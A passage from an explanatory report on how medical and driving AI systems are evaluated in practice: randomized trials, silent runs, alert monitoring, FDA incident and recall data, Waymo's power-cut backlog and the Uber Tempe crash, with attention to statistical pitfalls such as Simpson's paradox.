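Four days after that study ended, a trial with patients' health as its main outcome began in Penda's clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. None of the researchers worked for OpenAI, though some worked for Penda.

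The outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The usual way to compare such figures is the odds ratio, which is the odds of failure with AI divided by the odds without. A value below 1 favours AI. The raw figures give

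(102/4,591) / (94/4,560) ≈ 1.08,

which is slightly worse with AI. But the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08, which leans towards a benefit.

The two figures can point in opposite directions because the adjusted one comes from a model that allows each clinic and each clinician to have a different underlying failure rate. Patients were unevenly spread. The Kawangware clinic had 329 patients with AI and 24 without, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 with AI and 585 without. If failures are common at a clinic where most patients are in the AI group, the raw figures will attribute the clinic's failures to AI. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

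| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where failures are common | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic where failures are rare | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 68 of 3,000 (2.3%) |

AI reduces failures at both clinics, but the overall failure rate is higher with AI because two-thirds of the patients in the AI group attended the clinic where failures are common. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Differences among clinicians can have a similar effect. In the raw figures, a clinician who saw 300 patients counts ten times as much as one who saw 30, while the statistical model weights them more equally.

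The estimates for 14 of the 16 individual clinics favoured AI, which fits this explanation. However, the method pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall average, so the 14 results are not independent confirmations.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate of AI's effect, but it does not establish a benefit. The trial's estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. Because the trial recorded fewer than 200 failures, a few more among these patients could shift the result.

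Harm was too rare to compare reliably. Seventeen patients without AI and 14 with it died or were hospitalized, and reviewers linked none of these events to AI Consult.

### How clinicians responded to red alerts

A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 (91.8%), and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The 91.8% is not a positive predictive value, because advice can be safe without being needed.

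Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%). At least 484 of these responses followed some or all of the advice, since only 232 ignored it. Most of the advice was sound, so the clinicians' usual mistake was probably leaving out something useful.

This trial therefore tested AI Consult as clinicians used it, not what would happen if they followed all its good advice. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had coached and ranked clinicians in the 2025 study. Many clinicians in the group without AI had probably used AI Consult before the trial. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

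### Better decisions without clearly better outcomes

Decisions did appear to improve. When the panel rated notes from 2,000 visits, the notes from clinicians with AI were more likely to contain an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 cost of running the model. However, whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly did not clearly change. As in the 2025 study, fuller notes may account for part of the higher ratings.

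Patient outcomes did not clearly improve, partly because most errors in primary care have no serious consequence within two weeks. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. If every failure resulted from a treatment error and AI prevented 13% of those errors, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%.

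Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Under the same assumptions about chance and about patients who share a clinician, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.75% would take roughly 140,000 patients, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as large as the 2025 study would imply.

Two weeks is also too short to see some benefits. For example, treating high blood pressure can prevent a stroke years later, although the trial found no clear difference in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure.

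Some outcome measures can make better care look worse. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have wanted medicines they didn't need. A tool that stops unnecessary prescriptions could therefore lead more patients to seek care elsewhere, and so appear to fail on this measure.

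### Germany: a warning after the radiologist has decided

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study of an AI system made by Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

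The system uses two thresholds, like the yes-or-no version of Chow's rule. It tags the least suspicious 57% or so of examinations as "normal" and marks the most suspicious 1.5% for a possible warning. It gives no prediction for the remaining 42%. The radiologists still read every examination, including those tagged normal.

The warning appears only after a radiologist has read the images as normal. It highlights the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. The "normal" tag, however, is visible before the first reading. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may reduce unnecessary recalls through automation bias. It could also make a radiologist less likely to notice a cancer the system missed.

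The AI group consisted of women for whom at least one radiologist used the system.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw figures | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, raw figures | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall was 2.5% lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

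As in Kenya, adjustment reversed one of the comparisons, but PRAIM had no random assignment to limit the differences between groups. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination and could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some used it to read the tagged examinations and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first lacked a useful zoom feature. As a result, 47% of examinations in the group without AI had no "normal" tag, compared with 41% in the AI group.

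Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan when they learned of this. The new analysis adjusted for the tag and for which radiologists had read the images, and gave most weight to radiologists who had worked both with and without AI. The AI group's examinations were less suspicious, so adjusting for the tag alone should have raised that group's recall rate relative to the other group's. The reversal probably occurred because radiologists who recalled more women also used AI more often.

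The researchers then checked the method on a placebo comparison that should have shown no effect. They found a 0.8% difference in detection and took this as a sign that no bias remained. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so bias could still explain much of the 17.6%.

The records of the warnings give more direct evidence. In the AI group, the system marked 3,959 examinations for a warning, and it showed the warning in 2,233 of them after a radiologist had read the images as normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these warnings. The consensus conferences recalled 541 of the women, 204 of whom had cancer.

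About one warning in 11 therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, but the warnings also led to 337 recalls of women without cancer. The 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some. Nobody knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct, but follow-up over two to three years should reveal some of the cancers that radiologists dismissed.

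The "normal" tags were sometimes wrong too. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations with this tag in the AI group, or about one in 7,700. Cancers that both the system and the radiologists missed will become known only later.

### Spain: images that no radiologist reads

Eisemann and colleagues also used the PRAIM data to estimate what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recall would have been 15.0% lower. A trial in Córdoba tested a similar strategy.

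Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, enrolled 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. In the AI strategy, the Transpara software classified low-risk examinations as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Each examination also went through standard double reading, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, by the software's developer, ScreenPoint Medical. The women therefore kept the protection of human readers, and the researchers could compare both strategies on the same images.

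The trial's abstract, reproduced on cancer.fr, reports that the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and increased cancer detection by 15.2%, from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also increased recalls by 14.8%, and the results did not rule out an increase above the trial's preset limit. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5% but says the strategy met the limit, which contradicts the abstract.

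For every 1,000 women, the strategy found one more cancer and recalled about seven more women, six of whom did not have cancer. Detection and recall rates rose with ordinary digital mammography but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which combines several X-rays into a three-dimensional image.

The German calculation had suggested about 15% fewer recalls, and the Spanish trial found about 15% more. One possible reason is how each programme decides whom to recall. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study of the Córdoba programme, reports that a woman there is recalled if either radiologist thinks it necessary, with no consensus conference to filter out doubtful cases. The two programmes also used different software, and PRAIM's radiologists saw the software's warnings only after making their own decision. Nobody has tested which of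 these differences matters most, so a hospital cannot assume that one programme's recall rate will apply in another.

### From finding cancers to helping patients

A higher detection rate helps patients only if earlier treatment prevents harm. In PRAIM, radiologists found one more cancer per 1,000 women in the AI group than in the group screened without AI. Of these extra cancers, 0.6 per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these growths would never become dangerous, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. The increase in invasive cancers, 0.4 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

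Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, are a better guide to whether screening has missed something important. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, one radiologist read the low-risk images in the AI group and two read the high-risk ones. Unlike in the Spanish strategy, a radiologist read every woman's images.

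ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports that over two years there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a 12% reduction. If each group had about 50,000 women, that would be roughly 78 cancers compared with 88. A difference of ten could easily be due to chance, so these figures alone do not show that AI prevented interval cancers.

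## Observations of systems in everyday use

Hospitals and companies also learn about AI systems by observing them in everyday use, without randomly assigning who uses them. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, such as poor lighting in a clinic or a power cut. Such observations are weaker evidence than a randomized trial of whether a system does more good than harm, because there is usually no similar group without the system for comparison.

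### The first Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the Epic sepsis model, and the University of Michigan paused its alerts in 2020. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), tested the model on 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospitalizations. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations, and the model's c-statistic was only 0.63.

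*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two emergency departments in Houston, cites an earlier result of 33% sensitivity and 12% positive predictive value for admitted patients. At those rates, about 190 of every 1,000 hospitalizations would have an alert, and 23 of those would involve sepsis. Another 47 patients would develop sepsis without an alert.

Wong and colleagues found the Epic Sepsis Model substantially less accurate than Epic had reported. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. But one of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to define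 sepsis and its onset.

Timing matters because the model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the doctor learns little from a score that rises after the order, even if it is accurate.

### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the new version through 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it to their own patients. For each health system, they set the alert threshold at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

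| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of patients with an alert who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The original model ran silently on the same patients and performed worse at every site, with c-statistics from 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values from 7% to 14%. The new model is therefore an improvement, but the same score means different things at different sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

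The last row of the table shows a gap in the model's coverage. Epic advises hospitals not to use the scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If they had counted these patients as missed, sensitivity at Michigan would have fallen from 60% to about 42%.

The number of false alarms depends on how researchers count them. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals around Boston while a new sepsis model ran in shadow mode. Evaluations often count each hospitalization once, using the patient's highest score. By that method, the model had a c-statistic of 0.86 and produced six false alerts for each true one.

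However, the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to deal with alerts as they arrive. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked, for each hour of a patient's stay, whether a high score in the previous two hours was followed by sepsis in the next eight. The c-statistic fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

Wong and colleagues recommend muting further alerts for a while after the first, and calculate that an eight-hour pause would greatly reduce the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues applied an eight-hour pause, the c-statistic dropped to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which then mutes the alerts closer to the onset. The Boston hospitals had not adjusted the model to their patients, so a locally adjusted version might do better. A hospital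 that plans to mute alerts should still test the model with muting switched on.

### Why accuracy does not show benefit

None of these studies shows whether the alerts save lives. To find out, a hospital would need to know how similar patients fared without the alerts, and patients at other hospitals are a poor comparison. In the four-system study, 97 of 1,345 patients with sepsis (7%) died in hospital at Michigan, compared with 309 of 2,326 (13%) in Oregon, although both hospitals used the same new model. If only Michigan had used it, someone could easily have credited the model with its lower death rate.

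Comparing hospital patients who had alerts from an AI model with those who didn't is a poor way to judge whether the alerts reduce deaths, because the model picks out the sicker patients. A hospital could compare deaths before and after it installs the model, but its patients, staff and treatments may have changed too. Introducing the alerts on different wards at different times would help, since a change that affected the whole hospital would also appear on the wards that don't have alerts yet.

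The alerts can also affect the accuracy figures. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics and the patient showed signs of organ failure. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore create the record that makes it look correct. Successful treatment can have the opposite effect, making a correct alert look false. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably at any of the four systems after the new model arrived, which is reassuring, but the two effects could have cancelled out. Running both models without showing staff the alerts would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

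### Thailand: the cost of a refusal

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so clinics photograph patients' eyes to look for early signs. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics that were trying Google's system for reading these photographs. Before the system arrived, nurses emailed normal-looking images to a specialist in batches covering several weeks, and usually waited another week or two for the results. The system could give an answer while the patient was still there.

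Google's system rejected more than a fifth of the images without giving an answer, according to an MIT Technology Review report on the study. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a certain standard, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

If a patient needs a usable photograph of each eye, and a fifth of photographs fail at random, 36% of patients will have at least one photograph refused. A dark room probably spoils both photographs, which would bring the share of patients affected closer to a fifth. Either way, a clinic that plans for a few referrals a day would have far more.

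When the system refused an image, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected images. They were especially frustrated when they could see no sign of disease and thought the trip unnecessary. Beede and colleagues report that most nurses felt able to tell whether an eye was diseased, but not how badly. The system was therefore refusing some cases that the nurse might have been able to judge.

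Under Chow's rule, a referral here would carry a high penalty, because the patient has to travel and might never make the journey. Better lighting would reduce refusals without changing the model. Accepting poorer images would also reduce them, but could lead to more wrong answers. To choose between a stricter and a looser image standard, a clinic would need to know how many refused patients reached the specialist and how many of them had the disease. Interviews with nurses can't provide those numbers, though they can show why refusals happen.

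### London: a threshold that no longer fitted

A silent run can reveal a bad threshold before it affects anyone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of Google's mammography system at 12 London sites, belonging to two screening services, between November 2023 and February 2024. The system analysed images from 9,266 women, but its results did not influence their care. Some of the researchers worked for Google.

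The team had set the threshold for each service using older images, mostly from 2016, aiming for the system to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first human reader did. After about two weeks, they saw that it was recalling far more and chose a new threshold.

| Share of women recalled | Service 1: system | Service 1: first reader | Service 2: system | Service 2: first reader |
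|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| New threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The change brought the first service to the target, but the second was still 5.3 points above its human readers. The system ranked the newer images as well as the older ones, with a c-statistic of 0.98 for both, even while it recalled two or three times as many women as the human readers did.

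Kelly and colleagues think several things had changed since 2016, including the X-ray machines, the women screened and the human readers, who now recalled fewer women without cancer. The system's recall rate already differed between machines in the older data, at 10.9% for women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% for those imaged on an older one. But the newer machine had produced only about 6% of the images from those two models, so it had little effect on the overall recall rate.

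The researchers monitored recall rates because they did not yet know which women had cancer. Monitoring these rates allowed them to act within two weeks, but the rates varied considerably from week to week for both the system and the human readers, which makes a gradual change hard to spot. Screening found only 73 cancers during the whole run, too few to tell whether the stricter threshold missed more cancers. Kelly and colleagues estimate that reliably checking one group of women, such as those of a particular ethnicity, would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations from that group alone.

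### Alerts that fail silently

The London team noticed the problem because the system recalled too many women. An alert that fails to appear gives no such sign, and some of the faulty drug alerts that Wright and colleagues collected failed this way. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* explains that an alert can start to malfunction when a hospital changes its software, policies or way of working, even if nobody has edited the alert itself.

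Counting how often each alert goes off can reveal faulty alerts. Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Boston, began doing this after introducing new record software in 2015. It ran each new or revised alert silently for at least two weeks, then monitored it for at least two more after staff could see it. The silent period revealed a fault or clear room for improvement in 92 of the first 248 alerts. Another check after release found problems with 45, nearly all caused by moving the alert into the live system.

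The counts showed several kinds of fault. A reminder to record a patient's main diagnosis was going off for more than 1,000 patients a day in silent mode because it wrongly covered emergency departments and surgical areas. Automatic monitoring of the counts also revealed that an alert with advice on ordering scans was not appearing when it should, because of a problem with another company's web service that the alert depended on.

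An alert count that doesn't change after a correction can also reveal a problem. Partners corrected a reminder about preventing blood clots, but it kept going off as often as before. The number of alerts fell only after a software upgrade fixed an error that had stopped the correction from working.

Partners also wrote a program that looks for changes in the daily counts and flags alerts that may need attention. In a test on 380 graphs, it had a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 96.2% and a positive predictive value of 30%. These figures imply that it flagged about 20 graphs, six of them correctly, and missed two real changes. A team can manage 14 false leads among hundreds of alerts because investigating them doesn't interrupt patient care.

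Counting alerts works less well for an alert that has never functioned properly, because the count doesn't drop. One Partners alert warned nurses when they were about to give a drug too soon after the previous dose, but it did not appear for student nurses. Someone noticed the fault and reported it. The count can also stay level if an alert starts missing some patients and wrongly flagging others, so a hospital still has to check cases in which no alert appeared.

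### San Francisco: when every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for an answer. This referral usually takes little time.

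Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and added to congestion. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that the first lights failed around noon and that the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later.

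829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company classed as needing outside help, though it says some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

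Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who called it an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. An example with invented numbers shows how a well-staffed service can fail this way. Suppose 800 cars each send an average of one help request an hour, and the remote staff can answer 1,200. If the requests are unrelated, the hourly total has a standard deviation of about 28 (the square root of 800). The staff's spare capacity of 400 requests is about 14 times that, so they should almost never fall far behind.

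In a power cut, the requests share a cause. Suppose each car now needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving. The 800 cars would together send 4,800 requests an hour if they never had to wait. But a waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing when 600 cars are standing still, each waiting half an hour, and the 200 still moving send only as many requests as the staff can answer.

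A company that planned its staffing from monthly averages would not anticipate the queue, because a six-hour power cut like the one in the example would add only about half a percent to the month's requests. Preventing the queue would require four times as many staff, nearly all of them idle on a normal day. Waymo would not tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car, so outsiders can't calculate how close it was to its limit.

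Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, according to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. That is difficult if they handle each request separately. The wait also changes the calculation in Chow's rule, which assigns a fixed penalty to a referral. Waiting half an hour for confirmation in the middle of a junction is much more disruptive than waiting a few seconds, so a car should need less certainty to proceed as the queue grows, provided that it can still cross safely.

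Waymo says it set up the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and is now adapting them to its larger fleet. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives every car there the same information and reduces the number of requests. This deals with the power cut once instead of hundreds of times, but a mistake in marking the area would affect every car in it.

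Hospitals face a similar risk. A faulty scanner or a change in laboratory software could make a system decline to answer for every patient in one morning, and the staff who normally handle a few referrals a day would receive all those cases at once.

It is still unclear how much Waymo's cars added to the congestion. The company blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the power cut and the number of dark signals, which would have slowed traffic even without driverless cars. Estimating the cars' effect would require comparing these streets with similar ones that had dark signals but few or no Waymo cars. Knowing how long the stopped cars blocked traffic would also help, but Waymo declined to tell the city that as well.

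## Incident reports and investigations

Monitoring depends on someone deciding in advance what to count. An incident report can reveal a problem that nobody was counting, but only if a person notices the harm and reports it. Investigators can then reconstruct that case in much more detail than routine records allow.

### How a harm becomes a report

Suppose a sepsis model fails to flag a patient, and she dies two days later. Before anyone can report this, someone has to notice that her treatment came late and suspect that the infection was not the only cause of her death. They have to link the delay to the software, which is difficult because there is nothing on the screen to show that an alert was missed. They also have to know who accepts such reports and find the time to write one.

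Cases drop out at each of the four steps. If half get through each step, one in 16 becomes a report, so 160 harmed patients produce ten reports. If staff then learn to link every harm they notice to the software, the number of reports doubles to 20, although no more patients have been harmed. A rise in reports can therefore mean that a system has become more dangerous or that people have become better at reporting.

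Some kinds of failure are less likely to be reported than others. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, give the example of triage software that doctors find useless. The doctors may ignore it, and because people don't ordinarily think of a lack of usefulness as something to report, the regulator never hears about it.

### Reports to the US device regulator

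The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database called MAUDE of adverse events involving medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Importers and health care facilities have reporting duties too.

Babic and colleagues matched the database to a list of AI devices that the FDA had cleared. Their dataset covers 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Most of the reports (594, or 63%) are about two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. The researchers say that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure is hard to reconcile with their own table, in which the four most-reported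 product types account for only 82%. Reports about AI devices may be no more concentrated than others, but they provide very little information about most of the devices.

Many reports also lack basic facts:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
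| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The published counts give 65%, not 73%, for the second row, which is still well above the general figure. The missing locations matter most for AI, because a model that works in one hospital can fail in another. Without the locations, nobody can tell whether 20 reports came from 20 hospitals or from one whose patients differ from those in the training data.

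The categories can also mislead. Reporters classed 91% of the events as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and two as deaths. Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, and both reports indicated no link to the device. One "injury" involved a patient whose heart scan analysis had wrongly come back negative, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst, not the software. The only two reports about a system for remotely monitoring hospital patients were classed as malfunctions. In both, the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither failure seriously harmed a patient, but a repeat could kill someone.

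The reporting system dates from a time when devices were physical objects such as stents and hip implants. If an implant cracks, examining that one implant can reveal the fault. But if a model gives a man an 80% chance of having a disease and he turns out to be healthy, the model is not necessarily faulty, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Babic and colleagues imagine a model that gives 100 patients an 80% chance each when only 30 of them are ill. The model is badly calibrated, yet each of the 70 healthy patients, taken alone, looks like one of the expected one in five. Likewise, a model's higher error rate for one ethnic group appears only when someone compares many patients.

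Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months on significant changes to a model's training data or conditions of use. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results. The FDA would then depend less on doctors or patients noticing a fault, but it would depend on companies to look for faults in their own products.

### Why a count is not a rate

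The glucose monitor had 275 reports and the remote monitoring system had two, but these counts don't show which is safer. Suppose people used the glucose monitor 50 million times and hospitals used the remote system 20,000 times. The glucose monitor would then have 5.5 reports per million uses and the remote system would have 100, so the remote system would look far worse.

These rates still count reports rather than failures. If users reported one in 100 of the glucose monitor's failures and hospitals reported half of the remote system's, the true failure rates would be 550 and 200 per million, and the glucose monitor would again have the higher rate. These usage and reporting figures are invented because MAUDE has no real ones. Babic and colleagues add that a product may have many reports simply because its manufacturer is diligent about filing them.

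### What recalls add

A recall is firmer evidence of a problem than a single report, because a company has decided it must correct or withdraw a product. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), a median of 458 days after authorisation.

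| Study of the device's clinical performance | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled, but the difference shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. The recall difference is therefore weaker evidence for testing devices on patients first than it initially seems. After adjustment, devices with no information about a study had a 39% higher risk of recall at any given time than devices with a study (hazard ratio 1.39). The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference or a slightly lower risk. The researchers counted a factor as raising the risk if their model gave at least an 80% probability that it did, which is a lenient standard.

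Product type was more clearly associated with recalls. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices. After adjustment, the hazard ratio was 4.45, with an interval from 1.92 to 10.66. Some of these recalls may have been unrelated to AI.

Even a stronger association would not prove that clinical studies prevent recalls. A company that pays for a study may also write better software, and a company that monitors its product closely may recall it for a fault that a careless competitor never finds. The study also had no data on how often people used each device, and a fault in a rarely used product may never be found.

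Ren and colleagues say that the most common trigger for recalls was problems with how people used the devices. Such problems appeared in the records of 12 recalled devices, compared with 11 for software problems and 10 for faulty output. But these records list every problem reported for a device up to August 2024, so they do not establish why a company recalled it.

The researchers also searched for manufacturers' safety notices in 18 European countries. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found neither a MAUDE report nor a European notice. Some manufacturers may have found the fault themselves, and searching by product name may have missed some records. Even so, finding nothing in either source would have given a hospital little reassurance.

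### Public incident databases

Public AI incident databases cover harms in any field, including harms that no regulator records. Much of their material comes from news stories. A developer can search them for failures elsewhere and test a new system for the same faults. But each database has its own criteria for what counts as an incident, according to the NIST survey of monitoring.

Relying on the press also distorts the mix of cases. Suppose AI systems contribute to ten deaths and 1,000 lesser harms in a year, and journalists report half the deaths but only 1% of the lesser harms. A database built from their stories would contain five deaths and ten lesser harms, so deaths would make up a third of the entries but only about 1% of the actual harms. Well-known companies and new kinds of failure also attract more attention, and a dramatic case can lead reporters to look for similar ones. A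 sudden increase in entries may therefore result from a change in news coverage rather than a change in the systems.

Incident databases are better at showing that something can happen than at showing how often it does. To learn why it happened, someone has to investigate, usually with access to records that journalists don't have.

### Tempe: a warning 0.2 seconds before impact

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the car's data and a video of the operator. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

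| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "other" and "vehicle", and predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | The software classes her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | The software classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
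| 1.2 | The software classes her as a bicycle in the car's path. It is too late to steer around her, and the software holds back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors therefore detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software did not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no direction of travel. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

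Uber had added the one-second delay to reduce false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software would check the hazard and the operator could take over. But the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began, so the operator had to notice the danger unaided.

After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. If the car had immediately braked at the software's limit of 7 m/s² when it was 1.2 seconds from impact, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, and removing the delay alone would have achieved little.

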